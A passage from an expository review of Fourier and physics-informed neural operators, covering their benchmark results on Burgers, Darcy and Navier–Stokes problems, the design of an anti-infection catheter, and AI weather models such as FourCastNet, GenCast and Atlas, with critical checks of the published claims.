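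As in any neural operator, the number of weights does not depend on the grid, although a finer grid takes more computation and memory. *Isotropic Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) points out, however, that in two dimensions the number of weights grows with the square of the number of frequencies per dimension, which can greatly increase training time. In four dimensions, going from 16 frequencies per dimension to 32 multiplies the weights by 16, to 4.3 billion per layer.

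Later designs use fewer of these matrices. *Mondrian* (2025) compares the standard layer with a factorized one, which transforms the data along one axis at a time and needs about M × d × n² weights. In the four-dimensional example, that is 262,144 weights, about a thousandth as many as in the standard layer. However, the factorized layer no longer has a separate matrix for every combination of frequencies.

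### Accuracy in the experiments of 2020

Li and colleagues tested the network on three equations and compared it with existing methods. Unless stated otherwise, they trained on 1,000 examples from a numerical solver and tested on 200 more. The errors are relative, as in the earlier plate experiment.

For Burgers' equation, the network had to predict the velocity curve at time 1 from a random curve at time 0, with a viscosity of 0.1. The solver that produced the examples used the same method as the rod calculation, solving the heat part of the equation exactly in waves and advancing the nonlinear part in very small steps. It ran on 8,192 points, and the researchers made coarser versions of the examples by taking every second point, every fourth and so on.

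| Method | 256 points | 1,024 points | 8,192 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network applied to each point alone | 47.1% | 48.0% | 44.5% |
| Convolutional network | 9.6% | 18.8% | 32.4% |
| Graph neural operator | 5.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Compression to a few coefficients, then a network | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Multipole graph neural operator | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Low-rank network similar to DeepONet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
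| Fourier neural operator | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The Fourier network was the most accurate at every resolution. At 256 points, its error was about 30% lower than that of the next-best method, which resembles DeepONet. The comparison did not include DeepONet itself.

The second test was the plate of random patches from March 2020, whose equation is known as Darcy flow. The Fourier neural operator had errors of 1.0% to 1.1% on all four grids, compared with 2.4% to 2.6% for the reduced basis method, the most accurate until then. It was the first of the group's designs to beat the methods tied to a fixed mesh on this problem. The paper describes the improvement both as 60% and as nearly a factor of ten. Only the 60% figure agrees with its table, in which the error falls by a factor of about 2.5.

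The third and hardest test used the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, on a two-dimensional square whose opposite edges join. The field was the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. Given the vorticity up to time 10, the network had to predict it up to a later time. Lower viscosity makes the flow more chaotic, so the researchers used shorter forecasts at lower viscosities. They generated the flows on a 256 by 256 grid and reduced them to 64 by 64 for the comparison.

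The Fourier neural operator came in two versions. One predicts the next time step from the previous ten, then uses that prediction as input for the following step, a procedure known as a rollout. The other treats time as a third dimension and predicts the whole period at once.

| | Viscosity 0.001 | Viscosity 0.0001 | Viscosity 0.0001 | Viscosity 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
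| Forecast up to time | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Fourier, whole period at once | 0.9% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| Fourier, rollout | 1.3% | 15.6% | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| U-Net | 2.5% | 20.5% | 11.9% | 19.8% |
| TF-Net | 2.3% | 22.5% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
| ResNet | 7.0% | 28.7% | 23.1% | 27.5% |

The last three rows show convolutional networks. U-Net and ResNet come from image processing, and TF-Net was designed for turbulent flow. At the highest viscosity, the better Fourier network had well under half the error of any of them. That Fourier network had 6.6 million parameters, compared with U-Net's 25 million.

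The results were much weaker at lower viscosity. With 1,000 examples, every method had an error above 15%, and the version that predicts the whole period at once was barely better than U-Net (19.2% against 20.5%). Training on 10,000 examples cut those errors to 8.2% and 11.9%, a considerably larger improvement than changing the network made.

### Running on a finer grid

The paper also claimed that the model could perform zero-shot super-resolution, which means running a trained model at a finer resolution than any used in training, with no further adjustment. This claim made the design famous. A Fourier layer permits this because its weights apply to waves, which have a value at every point of the domain. To get a finer output, the program takes a finer input and evaluates the same waves at more points.

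Li and colleagues trained the version that treats time as a dimension on flows with 64 by 64 points and 20 moments, then ran it on 256 by 256 points and 80 moments, which is 64 times as many values. According to Li's doctoral thesis, *Neural Operator for Scientific Computing* (2025), this was the flow with a viscosity of 0.0001 and 10,000 training examples. The predicted vorticity looks much like the true vorticity.

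This is thin evidence for such a striking ability, since it consists of pictures of one flow with no error figure for the finer grid. Errors also stayed steady across resolutions in the Burgers and Darcy tests, but there the researchers trained and tested each network at the same resolution. Those tests show that the design works equally well on coarse and fine grids after training on each, but they don't test whether a network trained on one grid works on another.

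The coarse data also limited what the network could learn. A grid with 64 points along each side can represent at most 32 full waves from edge to edge, while one with 256 points can represent 128. The training examples had no information about the finer waves that only the 256-point grid can represent. The network can produce such waves through its nonlinear steps, but training didn't test whether they were right, and later researchers disputed how well this works.

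### Run time and the cost of the data

On a 256 by 256 grid, the Fourier network made a prediction in 0.005 seconds that took the solver 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speedup with both on graphics processors. The 2020 abstract described the speedup as "up to three orders of magnitude", which is generous. The summary of the corresponding chapter in Li's thesis omits that phrase, though the chapter repeats both timings. The network is faster mainly because it has four layers, while the solver takes thousands of time steps. Researchers later challenged comparisons of this kind.

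Li and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on an inverse problem, estimating the initial state of a flow from noisy readings at 49 points at time 50. Their method tries many possible initial states and compares the outcome of each with the readings. This required 30,000 predictions, which took the network two and a half minutes and the solver more than 18 hours. The network and the solver gave nearly the same estimate.

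However, the researchers first had to spend 12 hours generating examples and training the network, so this one problem took about 12 hours in total with the network and 18 without it. At these speeds the network starts to save time after roughly 20,000 predictions, which makes it an excellent choice for someone who needs a million simulations but a poor one for someone who needs ten.

Producing enough training examples becomes more difficult as the physics gets harder. Li writes that the flow with a viscosity of 0.0001 required 10,000 training pairs from the solver, and that for more challenging equations even a few pairs can take a great deal of computation. He suggests combining neural operators with numerical solvers so that the operators need less data.

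## From 2021: training on the equations as well as on data

The networks of 2020 learned only from examples. A solver produced each example from the governing equation, but the training did not use the equation directly. From 2021 researchers added the equation to the training, hoping to replace some of the computationally demanding simulations and to get reliable answers in situations that no example covers.

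Those situations matter most for discovery. Anandkumar argues that a model trained only on data is typically overconfident outside the range of its examples, and that its early successes may come from luck or from cases close to the training data. She mentions a project that announced 2.2 million new material structures. Experiments later showed that many of the materials did not work as predicted.

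### Measuring an error without knowing the answer

The PDE residual is the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equation. For the rod it is

r(x, t) = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x²

In units where α is 1, a rod that starts with the temperature curve sin(πx) has the true temperature exp(−π²t) sin(πx), and π² is about 9.87. If a network predicts exp(−9t) sin(πx), its rod cools slightly too slowly. The first term of the residual is then −9u and the second is +9.87u, which leaves 0.87u. This calculation uses only the prediction and the equation, so it doesn't require running a solver.

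A small residual isn't enough by itself, since a rod that stays at zero degrees everywhere and forever satisfies the heat equation perfectly. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, therefore also includes the ends of the rod (held here at zero) and the starting curve u₀:

R(u) = ∫∫ r(x, t)² dx dt + a ∫ [u(0, t)² + u(1, t)²] dt + b ∫ [u(x, 0) − u₀(x)]² dx

The constants a and b set how much each part counts.

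A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is an ordinary network that takes a position and a time and returns the temperature there. Training reduces R and uses no examples. The trained network is the solution for one starting curve, so if the flame moves ten centimetres, the engineer has to train it again.

The training often fails. In *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) explain that such networks learn broad features more readily than fine ones and that the outcome is sensitive to the training settings. Information from the start also spreads poorly to later times. The equation compares each point only with its immediate surroundings, so if a network wrongly predicts that a rod sits at zero from the tenth second onward, the residual is nonzero only around the tenth second, where the false part meets the true one.

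In one of their tests, a PINN trained for 76 minutes on half a second of fluid flow and still had an error of 18.7%. For scale, the solver in the 2020 experiments took 2.2 seconds on a different two-dimensional flow. Anandkumar writes that PINNs, even when they converge, are "typically not faster than numerical solvers". She helped develop a rival method, but this result is consistent with her claim.

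### The physics-informed neural operator

Li and colleagues kept the Fourier neural operator and changed its training. Their physics-informed neural operator (PINO) can learn from examples and from the equation together. With G for the network, the combined loss is

loss = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖G(aⱼ) − uⱼ‖² + λ (1/M) Σₘ R(G(aₘ))

The first sum compares the network's outputs with solutions uⱼ that a solver computed from N inputs aⱼ. The second applies the residual loss to M inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each example in the first sum requires a solver run, but inputs for the second take almost no computation to generate, so the program can draw new ones in every round of training. The trained network is still an operator, which works for a whole family of starting curves.

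Computing the residual requires derivatives of the network's output. With Fourier layers, these take fairly little computation, because the derivative of a wave is the same wave, shifted and multiplied by its frequency. The program differentiates the waves in the last layer, then uses the chain rule to carry the derivatives through the projection step.

The two sums can also use different grids, which Li and colleagues present as new. For Burgers' equation, their examples had 32 points in space and 25 in time, while they computed the residual on 128 points in space and 100 in time. They also tested the plate of random patches (Darcy flow) and Kolmogorov flow, a chaotic two-dimensional flow under a steady force, at a Reynolds number of 500. The Reynolds number is the ratio of a fluid's inertia to its viscosity, and flows become more turbulent as it rises. The errors below are relative, as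 before.

| Problem | Trained on | Grid of the examples | Finer grid | Finest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Examples only | 0.32% | 3.32% | 3.76% |
| Burgers | Examples and residual | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Darcy | Examples only | 5.41% | 9.01% | 9.46% |
| Darcy | Examples and residual | 5.23% | 1.56% | 1.58% |
| Kolmogorov | Examples only | 8.28% | 8.27% | 8.30% |
| Kolmogorov | Examples and residual | 6.04% | 6.02% | 6.01% |

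The rows for training on examples only give the zero-shot super-resolution errors that the 2020 paper lacked, and two of the three are poor. On Burgers' equation, the error rises about tenfold as soon as the network predicts on a finer grid than it was trained on, and adding the residual to training removes nearly all of that increase. On Darcy flow, the residual even makes the finer predictions much better than the coarse ones, because 11 by 11 points are too few to resolve the solution and the residual is applied on a 61 by 61 grid.

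The improvement on the chaotic flow is smaller, and the comparison somewhat favours the residual, because the network had 2,200 starting flows for the residual but solver data for only 800. The error was 6.2% with no solver data and 5.0% with solver data for all 2,200 flows. Most of the accuracy therefore came from training on the equation, though solver data still helped.

### Fine-tuning on a single case

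A user who needs more accuracy can continue training the network at run time on a single case, by reducing the residual for that case. An optional term keeps the output close to the network's original prediction. Li and colleagues tried this on a Kolmogorov flow four times as long as the one in the table above.

| Method | Solver examples beforehand | Equation-only inputs beforehand | Error | Time for one case |
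|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | 0 | 0 | 18.7% | 4,577 s |
| PINO | 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 608 s |
| PINO | 400 | 0 | 0.9% | 536 s |
| PINO | 400 | 160,000 | 0.9% | 473 s |

The paper's text gives a 25-fold speedup over PINNs, but these times imply about tenfold. Most of the speedup comes from the network's design, since an operator with no earlier training needs only 608 seconds and earlier training cuts that by 22%. Li and colleagues suggest that adjusting the amplitudes of waves is easier than adjusting a solution point by point. But fine-tuning still takes eight minutes a case, which loses much of the speed that makes operators attractive.

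On a longer and smoother flow, which builds up from near rest, using the residual alone failed, with errors above 50% for both the PINN and an untrained PINO. With 4,800 solver examples, the error was 3.04% for the plain Fourier network, 2.87% for the PINO, and 1.84% for the PINO with fine-tuning. For fluid in a box with a sliding lid, fine-tuning without examples left an error of 14.5%, which is high for a result the paper calls accurate.

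### How far the residual can be trusted

The residual compares a prediction with the equation instead of with a solver's output. The true solution minimizes it even if the training examples came from a coarse simulation, which is why Anandkumar writes that a physics-informed operator can "potentially surpass" the accuracy of its training data. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because errors in the examples still affect the result through the first sum in the loss.

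The equation also has to be right. If an engineer enters an α that is 10% too high, perfect training produces the exact solution for a rod that conducts heat better than the real one. If nobody knows the governing law, training has no full residual to reduce, but a partial law such as conservation of mass may still be useful.

Inaccurate derivatives cause similar trouble. Suppose the rod carries a ripple with humps ten centimetres wide, and a program estimates the bend of the curve from differences between neighbouring samples. The estimate is 0.8% too low with samples one centimetre apart and 19% too low with samples five centimetres apart. A network with zero residual on the coarser grid would therefore make the ripple fade too slowly. Li and colleagues measured the effect on Kolmogorov flow, training without any examples. Making the time steps 16 times shorter cut the error from 5.8% to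 0.34% on their finest spatial grid, but only from 41% to 32% on their coarsest.

Turbulence combines several of these difficulties. The grid has to be fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies. If that takes too much computation, engineers use approximate equations for the eddies' average effect, and training on the residual then enforces the approximation. A small residual is also a less reliable sign of a small error in a chaotic flow, because a slight violation of the equation acts like a slight push on the fluid, and its effects grow with time.

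### Coarse grids first, and simpler physics

Each training step takes more computation on a fine grid. Curriculum training, which starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones, can reduce the total by training on a coarse grid first and then on finer ones. A neural operator's weights carry over from one grid to the next. In the Kolmogorov experiment, the residual's grid had about 32 times as many points as the examples' grid. If the computation per step is proportional to the number of points, doing nine tenths of the steps on the coarse grid would cut the total to about 13% of what training only on the fine grid would take. The fine stage has to correct the coarse stage's errors, such as ripples that fade too slowly. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of progressive training for fine-tuning, but their main experiments do not measure how much computation it saves.

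A curriculum can also simplify the physics. Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, first tested several published models that predict fluid flow. The models' errors were between 0.8% and 5.6% on the full Navier–Stokes equations, but between 13% and 31% on a simplified version that keeps only the terms for the fluid carrying itself along and for the outside force. The models had never trained on the simplified version, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, but a solver for the full equations would easily solve the simplified ones too.

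Ma and colleagues then trained networks on both the full and simplified equations at once, which adds training examples rather than a residual. Dropping pressure and viscosity cuts the time for a two-dimensional simulation step from 2.8 seconds to 0.11, so 24 simplified simulations take about as long as one full one. The group used half of the usual simulation budget for simplified runs and tested only on the full equations.

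| Problem | Full equations only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Same networks, higher viscosity than in training | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Navier–Stokes, 3D | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Reacting and diffusing chemicals, 2D | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (a model of flame fronts), 1D | 0.37% | 0.34% |

The method helped in every case, but by widely varying amounts. When the group moved the flame-front networks from a calm regime to a strongly chaotic one, the error was about 2% with either kind of training. The simplified version of that equation leaves out the term that makes it nonlinear, which may be why training on it helped so little in the chaotic regime.

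### The residual as an alarm

A tipping point is an abrupt and often irreversible change in how a system behaves. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (October 2026) describes models that can predict these changes in climate and other systems. The research began before the company's launch, with *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* by Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023).

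Records from before a tipping point contain no example of one. The group trained a recurrent neural operator, which carries a memory of earlier states, on data alone, all of it from such records. At run time, the program makes a rollout and checks each predicted state against a physical law. The network's predictions start to violate that law when conditions are far outside those it has learned. The program forecasts a tipping point at the first moment when the violation exceeds a threshold.

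To set the threshold, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues measure the violations in n forecasts from ordinary conditions. With probability 1 − δ, the observed share of violations below any given size differs from the true share by at most

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 such forecasts and δ at 0.05, ε is 4.3 percentage points. A user who accepts false alarms in at most 7% of forecasts would therefore choose a threshold that only 2.7% of the ordinary forecasts exceed. The guarantee covers false alarms but does not limit missed tipping points.

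The main climate test used a simplified model of low clouds over the ocean, which break up suddenly as carbon dioxide rises. With conservation of mass as its only physical law, the method forecast the break-up 2.45 years ahead with an error of about ten days. This result comes from one simulated run, and the real atmosphere is much more complex than the model. In simulations of a wing tilting slowly upward, networks trained at a Reynolds number of 1,000 also forecast the stall at 5,000. The only physical law used here was that the air neither compresses nor expands.

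### Following gradients to a better design

Engineers usually want to know which shape works best, and a neural operator can help because it is differentiable. A program can calculate how much its output would change with a slight change in any input. Training uses such gradients to adjust the weights. Inverse design leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. If p is a list of numbers that describes a shape and J is a score to minimize, such as the distance that bacteria travel, each step is

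new p = p − η dJ/dp

where η is a small step size. A solver that returns only fields needs five simulations to estimate this gradient for four shape parameters, one for the current shape and one for each small change. A neural operator gives all four derivatives in a single backward calculation. (Some solvers can compute gradients as well, but engineers have to build them for it.)

The search can also lead to a false optimum, which looks good only because the network's prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues had this problem when recovering the pattern of a plate's materials from its temperatures. With examples alone, the search found a pattern that was far from correct, even though its predicted temperatures closely matched the target. Adding the residual brought the recovered pattern close to the true one. Designers without such a residual can check the final design with an ordinary simulation.

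### The catheter

The best-known design from this line of work is a urinary catheter that hinders bacteria from swimming into the body. It came from university research at Caltech, published in January 2024 as *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024), more than two and a half years before Accelerated Understanding unveiled its model. Anandkumar, whose laboratory supplied the neural operator, was one of the paper's nine authors.

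Urine flows out through a catheter, fast in the middle and slowly along the wall. Near the wall, the uneven flow turns bacteria to face upstream, and they swim along the surface towards the bladder. In the group's simulations, a coating that kept bacteria three micrometres from the wall made little difference. Triangular ridges worked much better. A bacterium that reaches the tip of a ridge leaves the wall, and the slope sends it in a new direction. The flow is also faster and turns more strongly at the tip, which helps turn the bacterium back downstream.

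Four numbers describe the ridges: height, base length, tip position and spacing. Zhou and colleagues limited the height to 30% of the channel's width, to avoid clogging, and kept the ridges at least half a width apart. They ran 1,000 simulations on 50 graphics processors. Each simulation took half an hour to run, and the full set took ten hours. A version of the Fourier neural operator for irregular shapes then learned to predict where the bacteria end up. It maps the channel onto a line segment, applies its Fourier layers there and maps the result back. Training took 20 minutes and the gradient search 15 seconds.

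For a channel 100 micrometres wide, the best ridges were 30 micrometres high, which was the limit, and 62 micrometres apart. The design scored about 20% better than the shapes in the training data, and an ordinary simulation confirmed the predicted distribution of bacteria. The 2023 preprint, *AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters*, compared the 15 seconds with three days for a traditional solver. Including the ten hours of simulations removes most of that advantage.

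The group first watched *E. coli* under a microscope in flat channels with these ridges. All the upstream swimmers they observed turned back, but some bacteria collected in the sharp corners, so the researchers rounded the corners. They then 3D-printed tubes 1.6 millimetres wide with the ridges as rings, connected the lower end to a reservoir of *E. coli* and pumped liquid down from the other end. After an hour they cut the tubes into two-centimetre pieces, cultured the contents for a day and counted the colonies. The ridged tubes held about a tenth as many bacteria as smooth ones with no flow, and less than a hundredth as many at 8.9 millilitres an hour. Adults typically produce 25 to 60 millilitres of urine an hour, but the researchers chose low rates because contamination is worse when the flow is slow.

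It is less clear how much of the hundredfold cut came from AI. Anandkumar credits neural operators with designing the catheter. Caltech's *Aided by AI, New Catheter Design Prevents Bacterial Infections* attributes the hundredfold reduction to the triangular ridges that the team devised before the AI work, and says that the neural operator improved them by another 5% in simulations. The published study says the printed tubes followed the optimized design, but it compares them only with smooth tubes. On either account, most of the reduction came from the ridges themselves, and the neural operator refined their shape. According to the preprint, no such geometry can stop upstream swimming completely, especially when the flow is close to zero. The tube tests lasted one hour, but a patient may need a catheter for days or weeks.

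## 2022 to 2026: weather forecasts as a test on a real system

Most of the experiments so far compared a network with a numerical solver. Weather is a more public test, because predictions can be checked against the actual weather within days and the established forecasts are very good. The best-known neural operators for weather are the FourCastNet series, which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Caltech and other institutions began in 2022. Anandkumar is an author of its main papers.

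### FourCastNet

Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained FourCastNet on ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces ERA5 by combining observations with a numerical weather model, which estimates conditions where there were no measurements. The ERA5 grid has roughly a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator.

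The network takes 20 fields, such as wind, temperature and humidity at several heights, and predicts their values six hours ahead. A week's forecast is a rollout of 28 steps. The network was trained on about 54,000 snapshots from 1979 to 2015, first to predict single steps and then pairs of steps, with the second step starting from its own output. A separate network estimates rainfall.

FourCastNet is a hybrid design that, like a Transformer for images, uses patches of the map as tokens. Patches of eight by eight points give 16,200 tokens, so attention would have to compare 262 million pairs in every layer. FourCastNet instead mixes the patches with a Fourier transform. It also replaces the Fourier layer's separate matrix for each frequency with one small network that all frequencies share.

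Pathak and colleagues compared FourCastNet's forecasts with those of the European centre's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). FourCastNet was about as accurate for up to three days and slightly less accurate at a week. For the first two days it was more accurate for some important fields, including rain and wind. It underestimated the heaviest rainfall by about 35%, compared with 15% for the IFS, and its developers wrote that the IFS was generally more accurate.

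Its speed was the larger advance. On one machine with four graphics processors, FourCastNet produced a hundred one-day forecasts in seven seconds. The developers estimated that the IFS would need 984,000 machine-seconds to do the same. After adjusting for the IFS's finer grid, they reported a speedup of 45,000 times. Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in a second paper titled *FourCastNet*, put it at 80,000. The two systems ran on different kinds of machine, and the IFS calculates about ten times as many variables, but dividing the speedup by ten would still leave the network thousands of times faster.

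Training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day IFS forecast with 50 runs, so the network saved energy almost immediately. The fluid-flow network of 2020 needed some 20,000 predictions to make up for its preparation. FourCastNet needed far fewer because the European centre had already produced its training data.

### The trouble with flat maps

A grid of latitude and longitude distorts the globe. The 1,440 points in the last row before the North Pole lie on a circle about 175 kilometres around, so they are only 120 metres apart. Ten degrees of longitude span 1,100 kilometres at the equator but 190 kilometres at 80 degrees north. An ordinary Fourier layer applies the same weights to both distances.

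The layer assumes that opposite edges of the map meet. This is correct for east and west, but it also joins the North Pole to the South Pole, so a wave that runs off the top of the map comes back at the bottom. The resulting errors are small in a single step, but the false patterns near the poles grow in a rollout.

*Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the natural waves of a sphere. Each harmonic has a degree l, which sets how fine the pattern is, and an order m between −l and l, which sets how it is arranged around the axis. The degree 0 harmonic has the same value everywhere. For temperature, one harmonic of degree 1 is warm in the north and cold in the south. At degree 100, the warm and cold areas are roughly 200 kilometres across.

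Heat again shows why these waves are useful. If heat spreads over the surface of a sphere of radius R, each harmonic keeps its shape while its amplitude shrinks by the factor

exp(−l(l+1)αt/R²)

This is the rod's rule extended to a sphere. The factor depends on the degree but not on the order, because heat spreads equally in all directions.

### One weight for each degree

The new layer follows the same steps as the flat one, with spherical harmonics in place of flat waves. If û(l, m) is the amplitude of one harmonic, the layer multiplies it by a learned weight κ(l):

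new û(l, m) = κ(l) û(l, m)

With several channels, κ(l) is a matrix, as in the flat layer. The weight does not depend on m because of symmetry. If the pattern with the warm north is tilted by 90 degrees, its warm half is centred on a point on the equator, and the pattern becomes a combination of the other harmonics of degree 1. If the harmonics of degree 1 had different weights, the layer would treat the same pattern differently depending on where the poles were placed. Duruisseaux and colleagues explain that rotations play the same role on a sphere as shifts do on a flat domain.

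Sharing weights also makes the layer smaller. With degrees up to 100, it needs about 100 matrices instead of the roughly 5,000 needed if each harmonic had its own. However, the kernel then depends only on the distance between two points, not direction. Because Earth spins and has mountains, Bonev and colleagues added a learned map of positions, which is the only part of the network tied to a particular grid.

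The spherical network was only slightly better than flat networks at ordinary forecasts. On a standard score for the upper-air pressure pattern, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.873 after five days, and the best flat network scored 0.868. In longer simulations, a comparable flat network remained stable for 25 days, while the spherical one ran for a simulated year, or 1,460 steps, in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. The simulated weather remained plausible, although nobody can predict a particular day's weather a year ahead.

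This is good evidence that geometry matters, since the same group compared fairly similar networks. Anandkumar's claim that other AI weather models cannot do this because they "assume a rectangular domain" is too broad, because designers can build in the shape of the Earth without using a neural operator. Bonev and colleagues themselves note that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, works on a spherical mesh. They also mention an earlier convolutional network, laid out on the faces of a cube around the globe, that was stable for long periods, though its resolution was too low for regional forecasts. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) includes spherical Transformers.

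### FourCastNet 3 and its ensembles

Small errors in the starting state grow quickly in the atmosphere, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 40 of 50 forecasts show a storm reaching land, the chance of landfall is about 80%. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) built a network to produce such ensembles. It takes random noise as input along with the weather, and changing the noise changes the forecast.

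Training uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For ensemble members xᵢ and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Lower scores are better, and an ensemble scores better when its spread reflects its uncertainty. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, an ensemble of two members that both predicted 22 scores 2. Members that predicted 18 and 22 are just as far off, but their average difference, counting each member's zero difference from itself, is 2. Half of that is subtracted from the error, so they score 1.

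But the score is calculated separately at each place. Someone could shuffle the members' values at every point, and the score would stay the same although no member looked like real weather any more. FourCastNet 3 therefore also applies the score to the amplitudes of the spherical harmonics, which describe patterns across the globe. The network combines local filters with spherical layers in a ratio of about four to one. The local filters can respond differently to different directions, which makes up for the spherical layers' main weakness.

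Training took about 90,000 processor-hours, compared with 1,000 in 2022, although some of the hardware was newer. The network did not fit on one processor, so the developers used sharding, giving each processor its own part of the globe.

In tests on the weather of 2020, FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than the European centre's IFS ensemble and nearly as accurate as Google DeepMind's GenCast. It took one minute on one processor to produce a 15-day forecast. The developers report that GenCast takes eight minutes and that the IFS, which uses a finer grid, takes an hour on 96 conventional processors. A 60-day forecast took under four minutes and stayed stable, with realistic detail at large and small scales. This is evidence of realism more than of accuracy two months ahead. Anandkumar writes that the model surpasses other AI models in medium-range skill, but according to the paper it only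 comes close to GenCast.

### The rivals in 2026

GenCast uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and turns it into a forecast through many small corrections. Diffusion can work with several kinds of network. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, class GenCast as a graph-based model, along with its successor FGN and the European centre's AI model, AIFS. These models pass information along the links of a mesh that covers the globe.

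| Model | Developer | Network | How it makes an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | NVIDIA and partners | Spherical neural operator | Added noise, one pass per step |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Graph network | Diffusion |
| FGN (WeatherNext 2) | Google DeepMind | Graph network | Added noise, one pass per step |
| AIFS ENS | European centre | Graph network | Added noise, one pass per step |
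| Atlas | NVIDIA | Transformer | Three versions, the best a relative of diffusion |

The European centre made AIFS ENS operational in 2025, so its official AI ensemble does not use a neural operator.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several of these models on tropical cyclones. For storms from 2021 to 2023, FourCastNet 3 forecast the storm's position better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble in 58% of cases. GenCast did so in 68%, and it beat FourCastNet 3 in 62%. FourCastNet 3 was more accurate on peak winds for about the first six days. For storms in 2025, FGN beat the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases and an operational version of GenCast in 61%. FGN and FourCastNet 3 were tested on different storms, but the results do not suggest that the neural operator is ahead.

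On similar processors, Chalumeau and colleagues needed about one minute for each 15-day FourCastNet 3 forecast and 30 minutes for each GenCast forecast. GenCast is a diffusion model that runs its network 39 times for every 12 hours of weather, which probably explains most of the gap. FourCastNet 3 needs only one pass per step, as does FGN, a graph network.

Of the rival models, Atlas is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for neural operators. Kossaifi and colleagues describe it as a standard Transformer and argue that accurate forecasts don't require specialized designs. Their team included Nikola Kovachki, who helped develop neural operators, and Boris Bonev, the first author of the FourCastNet 3 paper. In their tests on 2020, the best version of Atlas was more accurate than GenCast for forecasts up to about seven days ahead, after which the difference was too small to detect. They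 leave comparisons with AIFS and FGN to later work.

The NVIDIA Research group that Kossaifi leads calls neural-operator learning its ["central methodological foundation"]. It also presents Atlas as an example of its work, so even researchers committed to neural operators chose a Transformer for weather forecasting.

Atlas also shows how a Transformer can handle a large field, in this case 78 million values per snapshot. The program first reduces the grid to one point per degree and groups the points into patches, which leaves 10,920 tokens and about 119 million pairs of tokens. A second network then restores the fine detail, using the last full-resolution snapshot and attention between close neighbours only. This works for weather partly because features smaller than about 70 kilometres are unpredictable over a six-hour step. The shortcut weakens Anandkumar's case against Transformers, though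 it may work less well where fine detail controls the outcome, as in the flow close to a wing.

### Extremes outside the record

A gray swan is an event that could happen but is so rare that the training data contain no example. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5 to test whether it could forecast such events. Its forecasts of everyday weather were hardly less accurate, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms properly. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network retained some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

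Record heat looks like a similar problem. A 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models predicted records better than AI models did. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this study mainly tested models that give a single forecast. Such a model learns to predict the average outcome, so if 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, it predicts 35 and misses the extreme.

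They compared ensembles instead, using land temperatures from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast. The gap was smaller when the forecasts were compared with weather station readings, where the AI models missed about half of the records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%. A simple statistical correction also cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

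This answers the complaint about heat records fairly well but leaves the gray-swan problem open. Wessel and colleagues count a record when a place is hotter than it was at that hour in that month in any year from 1979 to 2017, so the training data may still contain equally hot weather from somewhere else.

Anandkumar accepts that some AI models miss gray swans and argues that "we need physics-informed AI to push those boundaries further." Her argument is plausible, given how much the PDE residual helped in some earlier experiments, but the FourCastNet series has not tested it. The 2022 model had no physical constraints, and FourCastNet 3 builds in the shape of the Earth but not the equations of air flow. She also points out that ERA5 already contains physics, since a numerical model helped produce it.

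A model can learn some physical relationships from data alone. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues measured this link with a rank correlation, which is −1 when stronger winds always come with lower pressure. FGN's training scored wind and pressure separately, but the correlation in its forecasts was −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the European centre's best estimate of the real weather. FGN learned this relationship but still made the strongest winds too weak.

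### From one planet to physics in general

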